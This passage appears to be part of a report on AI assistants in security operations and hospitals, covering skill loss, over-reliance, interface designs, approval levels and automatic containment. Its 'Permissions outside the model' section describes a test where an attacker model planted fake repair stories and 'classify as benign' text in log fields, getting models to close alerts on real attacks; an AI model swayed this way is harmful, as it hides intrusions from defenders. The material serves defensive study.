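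Polyp software may also leave the user more to do than a language model does. It marks a place on the screen, and the endoscopist still has to judge what is there, so the mark is more like a tutor's hint than an answer. When an assistant writes "probably harmless, close the alert", the generalist has nothing left to work out. This difference might help explain why inexperienced endoscopists in Norway kept their skills while programmers who delegated their work learned little, but nobody has tested this.

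Assistants could also give juniors better cases to learn from. In the earlier example of a filter that removes most false alerts, a junior who investigated the filtered queue would see about 16 times as many real attacks per shift as one who picked alerts at random from the full queue. That would be a large advantage for learning, but if the assistant also investigates the alerts, the junior only sees more finished answers about attacks.

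The filter would also remove most examples of ordinary activity. In *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, Zorz (2026) describes how junior analysts have traditionally worked through the same phishing lures and malware patterns dozens of times until they knew what normal looked like. Some repetition is probably useful, but the five-hundredth false alarm from the same backup program seems unlikely to teach much. How much routine work a novice needs is an open question and probably depends on the kind of alert.

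### What security workers report

Researchers do not appear to have measured skill loss among experts or novices in a SOC yet. The most relevant evidence is a survey by Swimlane, a company that sells AI agents for security work. Swimlane questioned 500 security workers and leaders at American and British organisations that already used AI, and published the results in September 2026 as *The New SOC Career Ladder*.

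*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey in which 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills. But 43% said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities, and 35% said they had more time to investigate complex threats. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) reports that the survey found AI made it easier for some people to develop skills and harder for others.

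Zorz reports that 91% of those who said AI had held back their skills found their work more satisfying with it, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn. A manager could therefore see a contented team and not notice that its juniors were learning little.

The respondents' confidence is also a poor measure of their skill. Muncaster reports that 92% believed they could identify an incorrect or incomplete recommendation from AI. In Bono's phishing trial, professionals who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time. The groups and tasks differed, so this result does not prove that Swimlane's respondents were wrong about themselves, but it is a reason to test whether people can catch errors rather than rely on their belief that they can.

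Swimlane has a commercial interest in how people see AI in SOCs, and it surveyed only organisations that had adopted AI. Leaders also gave more positive answers than practitioners. About three-quarters of leaders said their organisation used AI extensively across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners, although the two groups worked for different organisations.

Existing records would not easily reveal skill loss, because an analyst's results with an assistant measure both of them together. Comparing those results with an exam taken alone can mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes this point about students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. Exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so AI need not be the cause of the gap. To detect skill loss, a SOC would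 have to test analysts on similar cases without the assistant at different times and compare them with colleagues who used it less.

### The first job in security

Many SOCs divide analysts into tiers. Newcomers in Tier 1 sort incoming alerts and pass the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues in Tiers 2 and 3. Assistants and agents take over this sorting more readily than other SOC work, and it has also been a way into the profession for people with little experience.

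In the Swimlane survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to start a career in security. Muncaster breaks this down into 37% who expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% who expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialised jobs in overseeing, checking and coordinating AI, and only 1% expected the career path to stay largely the same. These are forecasts by people who already work in security, and do not measure how many juniors employers have hired.

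Employers might instead move juniors up sooner. Muncaster also describes a 2025 report by another vendor, Abnormal AI, in which 44% of SOCs were developing plans to move Tier 1 analysts into more senior roles, and 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were holding back their careers. If those plans succeed, current juniors could benefit from AI. But organisations may not hire anyone to fill the jobs they leave, and people promoted early may lack the judgement their new work requires.

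Payroll data are more independent evidence, though not about security. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After accounting for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

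This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners before experts. But the researchers did not assign AI to firms at random, and other changes since 2022, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, may explain part of it. The occupations most exposed to AI include software development and customer service, whereas a SOC's hiring also depends on how many attacks it faces and what regulators require. The study gives a reason to look for the same decline in security jobs but does not prove that it has happened there.

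If employers do stop hiring juniors, the shortage of experts will take years to appear. Suppose a SOC has 12 senior analysts and loses two a year, and half of the juniors it hires become senior after three years. It must hire four juniors a year to keep its senior staff at 12. If it stops, it saves money at once, and for about three years the juniors already there continue to replace the seniors who leave. After that, the number of seniors falls by two a year. If the SOC notices only then and starts hiring again, the first new juniors will take another three years to become senior, and by then only six of the current seniors will be left.

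The SOC could hire experts from elsewhere, but only while other employers keep training them. Each employer has a reason to leave the training to others, because the juniors it trains may leave for a competitor. Assistants could ease the shortage if they helped juniors become experts in less than three years, or if a SOC needed fewer than 12 experts. Employers that cut junior hiring now are counting on one of these outcomes, though nobody has yet measured how quickly a novice becomes an expert with an assistant.

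## Interfaces that make the operator check

Since a hospital cannot wait years for its night-duty generalist to become an expert, it can instead change what the generalist sees and does before closing an alert. Researchers have tested several designs that encourage people to check an AI's advice. Most participants were online crowd workers or doctors, and there is little evidence from security alerts.

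### Asking for a judgement first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose. A security interface could hide the assistant's verdict until the operator has chosen "attack" or "harmless". This step is meant to reduce commission errors, because the operator can compare the advice with a judgment they have already made.

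In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

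| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, a gain of 19 percentage points, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the averages imply that forcing lowered the share of right answers from about 72% to 67%. Overall, forcing brought no significant gain. The gain and the loss cancel out when the AI is right about 80% of the time, and with a more accurate AI, forcing would reduce the total number of right answers. This is a rough estimate from one nutrition task. A SOC might still accept the loss if the mistakes that forcing prevents are missed attacks.

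Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose an interface based on staff preference could therefore easily choose the less safe one.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the low group's rise was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the ingredient alone (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%), so the evidence that forcing helps people with low need for cognition less is modest.

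### Reading before or after the AI's opinion

Radiologists name AI systems by when they are used in reading an image. In *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, a second reader gives its results after the radiologist has read the images, a concurrent reader gives them during the reading, and a first reader picks out the places for the radiologist to examine. An assistant that gives its verdict first is closest to a first reader.

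In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, while others saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. They took no longer than the first group, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer may have made them more confident in it, which would be dangerous in a novice.

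People can do better when they see the AI's analysis before answering, if the AI is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first and then revised, compared with 75% before any AI help. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so most of its advice was worth following. The researchers did not plant errors to test what happened when the advice was wrong.

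The customised model also showed a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. But their physicians were also more used to such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

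Answering before seeing an AI's suggestion can lead people to reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners judged images of the gullet before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended up wrong, while in 8% they changed a wrong first answer to a right one after seeing a correct suggestion. Non-experts were more likely than experts to make these corrections.

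Some interfaces interrupt only when the person and the AI disagree. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking people whether two photographs showed the same face. When advice appeared only if it contradicted their first decision, people followed wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Letting people request advice did not help overall either. They asked for it in about a quarter of trials and then tended to follow it.

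A reminder at the moment of disagreement had a larger effect on doctors. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 physicians diagnosed ten cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. A prompt about responsibility, shown when physicians disagreed with the advice, raised accuracy from 59% to 72%. Telling physicians at the outset that they bore full responsibility made no difference. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the prompt may have made physicians check more carefully or just accept more good advice. Each group had only 24 people, and Liu and Wu warn that such prompts could lose their effect as people tire of them.

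### Keeping the assistant's verdict independent

If the operator answers first, the interface must withhold that answer from the assistant, which may otherwise repeat it. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses still included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician could easily have mistaken this agreement for an independent second opinion.

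*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average when they also received a clinician's list of diagnoses that lacked it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for one Gemini 3 Pro configuration. The models also repeated many of the harmful next steps in the clinician's notes.

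Three newer models regained the lost accuracy when told that the clinician was uncertain. A safer design would have the assistant save its verdict before the operator types anything. If the operator then adds a fact, such as a phone call from a nurse, the assistant can use it to produce a second verdict without seeing the operator's opinion.

### Showing the evidence before the verdict

An interface can also show the log rows before the assistant's summary without asking for a judgement. This is meant to reduce omission errors, because the operator might notice something the summary leaves out. The closest test is the 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which let participants study the picture before the suggestion appeared. The results did not differ significantly from the design that required an answer, but the experiment could have missed a small difference. Waiting 30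 seconds on each of 60 alerts would add half an hour to a shift, and a tired operator could look at something else during the wait.

The alert queue also must not show the assistant's verdict. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists whose list of examinations already displayed the AI's "normal" label. Some read all the examinations labelled normal together in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest. A green label beside an alert could similarly lead an operator to hurry through the alert before opening any evidence.

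Raw logs may mean little to a novice. The screen can translate field names and mark an address that the account has never used before, but ordinary software should do this using fixed rules. If a language model chose which log rows to show, the operator would be checking the model's verdict against evidence the model had selected.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation should help the operator spot wrong advice before acting on it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations do this only if checking them takes much less effort than doing the task alone. They tested this by asking online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

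In one condition, the interface highlighted the AI's route through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where tracing a route unaided takes a lot of work, but not in small or medium ones. When the interface gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation.

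Vasconcelos and colleagues also coloured the route blue beyond the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus instead of one cent.

These results fit the earlier rule that a check is worth making when p × q × L > c. The highlighted route lowers c, the effort of checking, and the blue section also raises q by making the error easier to notice. The bonus raises L, the loss from being wrong. Caring a great deal about the outcome does little to help a novice operator if checking remains too difficult.

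In the maze task, every wrong answer also came with an explanation that exposed the error, an advantage operators seldom have. A fluent paragraph about a supplier's login is more like the maze's written directions. The interface could link each claim to the log row behind it, so that selecting "the account used a new address" opens the row with that address. This should make false claims easier to catch, but nobody seems to have tested it with novice operators.

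An operator has no row to open to check a claim like "No sign of malware". The interface would instead have to show which search returned nothing, what period it covered and when the machine last sent a record. This matters because a wrong "harmless" verdict misled the phishing analysts in Bono's study more than a wrong "malicious" one.

The assistant could also check these assurances before the operator sees them. Liu and Gao had a model verify each of a code scanner's claims in a separate request, then give its verdict after seeing which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Each check takes extra time and computing power.

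### Stated confidence

A confidence figure is meant to prevent overtrust by showing which answers most need checking. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the plain explanation. Kokje and colleagues cite three face-matching studies in which similarity scores did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice.

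Showing uncertainty can also make people reject good advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether containers held the right medicine. They were more likely to reject correctly filled medicines when an AI recommended accepting them but displayed its uncertainty than when an AI gave advice without uncertainty information or when they worked alone. In a SOC, the same reaction would mean more false alarms and perhaps machines being isolated unnecessarily.

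A confidence figure is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. An assistant may report 95% confidence in its reading of three login records without having searched the maintenance calendar, and the generalist would learn nothing about the calendar from that figure. A list of what the assistant could not check would be more useful here than a percentage.

An operator's confidence also needs to be interpreted with caution. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. An interface that records rising confidence as evidence of checking would therefore count trust in the AI as checking.

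### What would change the verdict

A counterfactual display shows what would have to be different for the assistant's conclusion to change. In one example from Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, the analyst sees that an alert would have lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. Some of the displays also had sliders for trying other values. Counterfactual displays could reduce omission errors by directing the operator to a fact that nobody has checked.

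In Rajhans's study, 24 participants each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four explanation styles. The combined display showed a confidence bar and let participants open further reasoning.

| | Confidence display | Plain-language reasons | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
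| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined and counterfactual displays produced significantly more correct decisions than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. The counterfactual display was the most tiring. These are useful early results, but the sample is small. With 24 people each judging four alerts per display, each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 16 decisions. Rajhans varied the order of the displays but does not say whether the same alerts appeared with each one, so some displays may have had easier alerts. People also spent about 20 seconds on each alert, far less than a real investigation takes.

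The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that any explanation style is better than giving the verdict alone. It also does not report how often the AI was right. If the AI was usually right, a style could have raised accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with it.

Rajhans calls the trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. An average score doesn't show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, so an interface that made people trust every wrong answer would score very well.

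Rajhans observed that novices tended to over-trust plain-language explanations, yet recommends them as the main style for junior analysts, with counterfactual explanations as a further step. For a novice working alone at night, the observation supports the reverse order. The assistant should first name the fact that would change its verdict and say how to check it, then give its reasons in plain language.

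### The hospital login, screen by screen

The sequence below combines these designs for the generalist at 2.40 a.m. It uses the version of the case in which a nurse reported a pointer moving by itself at 1.30 and the workstation's monitoring program stopped sending records at 1.55.

1. **The queue.** The alert reads "Unusual remote login, ward workstation, medication records". It has no verdict or reassuring colour. The assistant has already investigated and saved its verdict, which neither it nor the generalist can now alter.

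2. **The login record.** The screen shows all three logins, with the time, account and source address of each. A line above them gives the limits of the search: "This workstation only, successful logins only, past 24 hours." Fixed rules add two notes: "This account has not used this address before" and "Last monitoring record received at 1.55 a.m." A button widens the search to the whole ward.

3. **The generalist's judgement.** The screen offers "attack", "harmless" and "cannot tell", and asks which row or note decided the matter. It then asks, "Has anyone reported anything odd about this machine tonight?" The generalist chooses "harmless" because the account belongs to the supplier, but now remembers the nurse's call and types it in.

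4. **The assistant's verdict and its gaps.** The saved verdict appears: "Probably harmless. Consistent with remote maintenance." Beside it, in type of the same size, is a list headed "Not checked". It contains the maintenance calendar, which the assistant cannot open, any malware activity after 1.55 a.m., and whether the supplier had planned any work. A second verdict, which takes the nurse's report into account, reads "Uncertain".

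5. **The deciding fact.** The screen states, "If the supplier has nobody working tonight, treat this as an attack." It gives the supplier's number from the hospital's own contact list, since an intruder could have planted a number in a message or log entry. The generalist records what the supplier said, or that nobody answered, and then makes a final decision.

The generalist and the assistant both called the login harmless at first. An interface that interrupted only when they disagreed would have allowed the alert to be closed. Their agreement was weak evidence because both had relied on the same three rows, and neither had information about whether the supplier was at work.

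Nobody appears to have tested this sequence as a whole, and its parts may interact badly. It would also be too slow to use on every alert. If it added two minutes to each of 60 alerts, it would take two hours of an eight-hour shift, and the generalist would probably start clicking "harmless" just to reach the next screen. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In a hospital, these could be alerts about machines that patients depend on, or verdicts based on incomplete data.

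### When the first judgement is too weak

Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the assistant's verdict helps only if they can tell attacks from harmless events at least slightly better than chance. Suppose an assistant has marked 1,000 alerts as harmless, but 5 are attacks. An analyst who found 60% of the attacks and 20% of the harmless alerts suspicious would question 3 attacks and 199 harmless alerts, so about 1 in 67 of the questioned alerts would be an attack. A novice who found 30% of both kinds suspicious would question about 300 alerts, of which about 1 in 200 would be an attack, the same share as in 300 alerts picked at random.

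Inexperienced people can know more than their final answers suggest. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers judged harmless scans as well as experts did until they saw the AI's false marks. Recording their judgements before showing them the marks would have preserved these more accurate answers. A generalist who has never investigated a remote login may have no sound first judgement to record, even if they are good at spotting phishing emails.

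Operators can also make the same mistake as the assistant before they see its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who did not see the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant.

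The case should therefore go to a second person when the generalist chooses "cannot tell" or cannot point to any evidence for an answer. The same applies when nobody can obtain the deciding fact, for instance because the supplier does not answer the phone, or when the generalist and the assistant disagree and more searching cannot settle it. The hospital should not count an operator's agreement as a check on kinds of alert where that operator's past first judgements have been no better than chance.

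The interface should make this referral itself, because radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues were less inclined to consult a colleague after committing to an answer. The second person should first receive the login record and the nurse's report, and see the two earlier verdicts only after judging the case. Otherwise, an experienced analyst woken at three in the morning might just agree with them.

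## Deciding which actions the assistant may take and who must approve them

Better screens will reduce the generalist's mistakes but not eliminate them. The harm a mistake does depends on what the assistant and the generalist are allowed to do, and an organisation can limit this in advance. The scheme below sets those limits for the hospital. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, but there is evidence on several of its parts.

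### Four levels of authority

Three properties of an action determine who may order it. The first is whether it is reversible, meaning that somebody is likely to notice a mistake and can undo it before it does lasting harm. The second is how many systems it affects. Disabling an account, for example, affects every system its owner uses. The third is whether anyone's physical safety depends on what the action changes. If the hospital doesn't know, it should assume that someone's safety does.

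| Level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| The assistant acts alone | The action only reads data, or is reversible and affects a single item such as an email |
| The operator approves | The action is reversible and affects one machine or one person's account, and nobody's safety depends on it |
| A trained second person approves | The action is irreversible, affects several systems or people, or could interrupt care |
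| The assistant only supplies information | The action would change how a physical process or a piece of safety equipment runs |

If an action fits more than one level, the stricter level applies. The second person must be able to judge the evidence without the assistant. At the hospital, this could be an on-call security analyst, who would also ask the nurse in charge what the ward needs. An assistant that acts alone is an agent for that action, even if it only gives advice on everything else.

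Here are ten common actions, with what should happen if a request for approval goes unanswered.

| Action | Main reason for its level | Level | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the login records | Changes nothing | Assistant alone | No approval needed |
| Hold back one suspicious email | The recipient gets a notice and can ask for its release | Assistant alone | No approval needed |
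| Close an alert | A mistake may stay hidden | Operator, or second person if care depends on the machine | The alert stays open |
| Isolate an office laptop | Staff can quickly reconnect it | Operator | Isolate it after ten minutes |
| Disable an office worker's account | Staff can quickly restore it | Operator | Disable it after ten minutes |
| Isolate the ward workstation | Nurses check doses on it | Second person | Leave it connected and phone the next person on the list |
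| Disable the medication supplier's account | The supplier needs it for urgent repairs | Second person | Leave it active and phone the next person on the list |
| Make a detection rule ignore an account | Hides later alerts on every machine | Second person | Leave the rule unchanged |
| Erase and reinstall a computer | Destroys data and evidence | Second person | Leave the computer as it is |
| Change the ventilation settings of an operating theatre | Controls a physical process | Information only | The existing controls keep running |

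Every alert closure should need a second person. If the alert was real, the attack continues and nobody has a reason to look at the alert again, so closing it is irreversible by the definition above. Closing can still look like the safest change on the list, because it interrupts nobody and one click reopens the alert.

That would keep a second analyst busy all night, so the scheme makes an exception for machines that no care depends on. The operator may close alerts on these machines if the system reopens them whenever a new alert involves the same account or machine. This gives somebody a chance to notice a wrongly closed alert, but only if the attacker sets off another one.

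Splitting an action into smaller ones can also lower the level of approval needed. Blocking remote logins to the ward workstation would shut out someone using the supplier's password but still let nurses check doses, and the operator could approve it alone. The block would not stop malware already running on the workstation, so the second person would still have to decide whether to isolate it.

### A simulation of 73 attacks

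*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on automatic containment. The study simulated a 200-person organisation with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Detection software raised alerts, a language model assessed them, and a second simulation estimated how quickly each of two policies would contain the attacks.

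Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system isolated the affected machine or account as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
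| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by a person per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was much faster but stopped about half as many attacks. It took 16 actions a day, two of which targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the total to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were mistaken.

The low number of contained attacks probably has more to do with closing alerts than with isolating machines. Automatic containment acted on about 16 of the 76 alerts a day and sent 6 to a person, so it must have closed about 54. In a related test on the same 73 attacks, the detection software raised alerts for 39, and models that could close alerts freely left 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks with no open alert.

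The comparison makes human review look better than it would be in practice, because Canale describes the reviewer only by a delay, drawn from a distribution of working hours, and mentions no errors of judgement. A real person would miss some attacks. The reviewer would have to miss 15 of the 32, or 47%, to do as badly as the automatic policy. In Bono's phishing trial, professionals missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. An operator who mostly approves the assistant's suggestions could therefore lose the whole advantage of human review and still be slower.

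The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation would face, which makes automatic isolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Fourteen of the 16 daily isolations were justified. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, there would be 0.14 justified isolations a day and still two wrongful ones, so only about 1 isolation in 15 would stop an attack.

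An untested compromise would let the system isolate some machines automatically but never close an alert. If the attacks it stopped this way were among the 32 that human reviewers contained, the hospital could still contain all 32 and stop some of them sooner. People would still have to review about 60 alerts a day.

Canale tested another compromise, in which a fixed policy decided which alerts the model could close. Severe and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded and 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 kept none of those 25 from analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it kept 4 of 23 such attacks from analysts.

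Even in the first three periods, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This supports reopening closed alerts when a related one arrives. However, that policy cannot help with attacks the detection rules miss, and the system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for.

### Permissions outside the model

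A hospital needs more than an instruction telling the assistant never to isolate a ward machine without approval, and the same study shows why. Canale prompted the models to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data, then had another model play an attacker. It added text to fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for access, and could try again after each verdict.

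Plausible cover stories, such as an authorised repair with a ticket number, worked more often than direct orders such as "classify as benign", which rarely worked. The attacker got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close alerts for 56% of the 27 attacks tested within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 to close alerts for 17% of 24 attacks within four attempts. Requiring high confidence and a low risk score before an alert could be closed reduced these figures to 30% and 8%.

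An intruder with the supplier's password could similarly describe a session as an approved update. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the logs doesn't help, because a false description is not an instruction.

The hospital should therefore give the assistant's account only the rights it needs for actions it may take alone. A separate program should hold the rights to isolate machines and disable accounts. When the assistant requests an action, this program looks up the machine in the hospital's own inventory, determines the level, and waits for someone with the required authority to approve the action from their login. If the machine is missing from the inventory, the program treats it as one that patients depend on.

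The model's stated confidence should not lower the level of approval an action needs. The small models that Canale trained for this work gave 90% confidence for every answer, so a 90% threshold blocked nothing. The operator's account needs the same limits as the assistant. Otherwise the generalist could follow the assistant's advice and isolate the ward workstation by hand, without involving a second person.

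### Too many requests, or no answer

To limit approval fatigue, the hospital can set a ceiling on requests from the time available:

requests per shift = time set aside for approvals / time one proper check takes.

Two hours of review time allows at most 20 checks at six minutes each. This is well below the 48 that the alarm standards' target of one alarm every ten minutes would allow in eight hours. The 76 daily reviews in the simulation would take more than seven and a half hours at six minutes each.

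Requests above the ceiling should go to the on-call analyst rather than wait in the generalist's queue. Otherwise, an attacker could set off twenty harmless alerts and then start the real attack. If the hospital reaches the ceiling on most nights, it needs better detection rules or more staff, since raising the ceiling would only lead the generalist to approve requests without reading them again. There seem to be no trials of such a ceiling, so choosing the number is a matter of judgement.

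The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Let r be the chance that the alert is real, A the harm that acting now would prevent, and D the harm of an unnecessary interruption. Acting without an answer is better if

r × A > (1 − r) × D.

If 1 alert in 6 is real, the harm prevented must be more than 5 times the harm of the interruption to justify acting, and if 1 in 100 is real, more than 99 times. Interrupting an office laptop can easily meet the first condition, because a mistake takes up perhaps an hour of the user's time. A nurse who cannot check a dose may harm a patient, and the hospital can't estimate that risk well enough to leave the decision to a timer.

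The defaults also need to limit the number of automatic isolations in a given period. Isolating one laptop affects one person, but isolating forty in an hour causes an outage, which an attacker could bring about deliberately by triggering alerts. For example, after three automatic isolations in an hour, the program could require the second person's approval for the next one.

### Whether a second person catches the mistake

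Hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks prevent more errors than single checks. Only three studies were of good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no association between double checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

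Many double checks are not independent, which may explain why they achieve so little. In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses nearly always brought in a colleague, but the colleague checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In most of the others, the colleague already knew the first nurse's answer. These checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with single checks, and a double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

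A randomised trial in a simulated emergency department gave better results. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass, Elder and colleagues planted two mistakes, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. All the nurses who double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. Only 33% of those who double-checked noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

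Bono's phishing trial can illustrate how much an independent second review might help in security. Suppose an alert closes only if two people both call it harmless. An analyst who has seen a false "harmless" verdict misses the attack 46% of the time. If a colleague just agrees with the analyst, that rate doesn't change. If the colleague judges the case separately but sees the same false verdict, the chance that both miss the attack falls to 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. If the colleague doesn't see the verdict, it falls to about 8%, because people who hadn't seen it in the trial missed the attack only 17% of the time.

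These estimates are optimistic because an attack that fools one person is more likely to fool another. They still support the rule that the second person judges the case before seeing any verdict. They also suggest using this level sparingly, since a second person who is rushed may sign off with little checking.

### When the action reaches a physical process

The strictest level follows official guidance on operational technology (OT). In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance warns that a language model may invent plausible information, and concludes that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety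 decisions for OT environments".

The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, such as preventing harm from a dam or a wastewater plant. They do not forbid language models in OT, but they expect organisations to use them mainly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. An engineer could therefore use a model to detect a login to a ventilation controller at an unusual hour, then decide whether to disconnect the controller.

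CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant. This enforces the information-only level more reliably than an approval button, because a model without a connection can't change a setting even if an attacker manipulates it. Where AI influences a process, the agencies want people involved in decisions and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

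The guidance also advises organisations to plan for the AI's failure. They should define the level of performance below which they will stop relying on it, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and add the steps for bypassing the AI to their emergency plans. The agencies recognise that staff may lose the skills needed for manual control. A hospital that planned to run its ventilation by hand if the AI failed would need somebody on duty who had recently practised doing so.

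The guidance is voluntary and cites no trial comparing plants that follow it with plants that don't. The argument for its main rule is still strong, because a model's mistake about a physical process can injure people before anyone can undo it, while a mistake about an office laptop wastes some working time.

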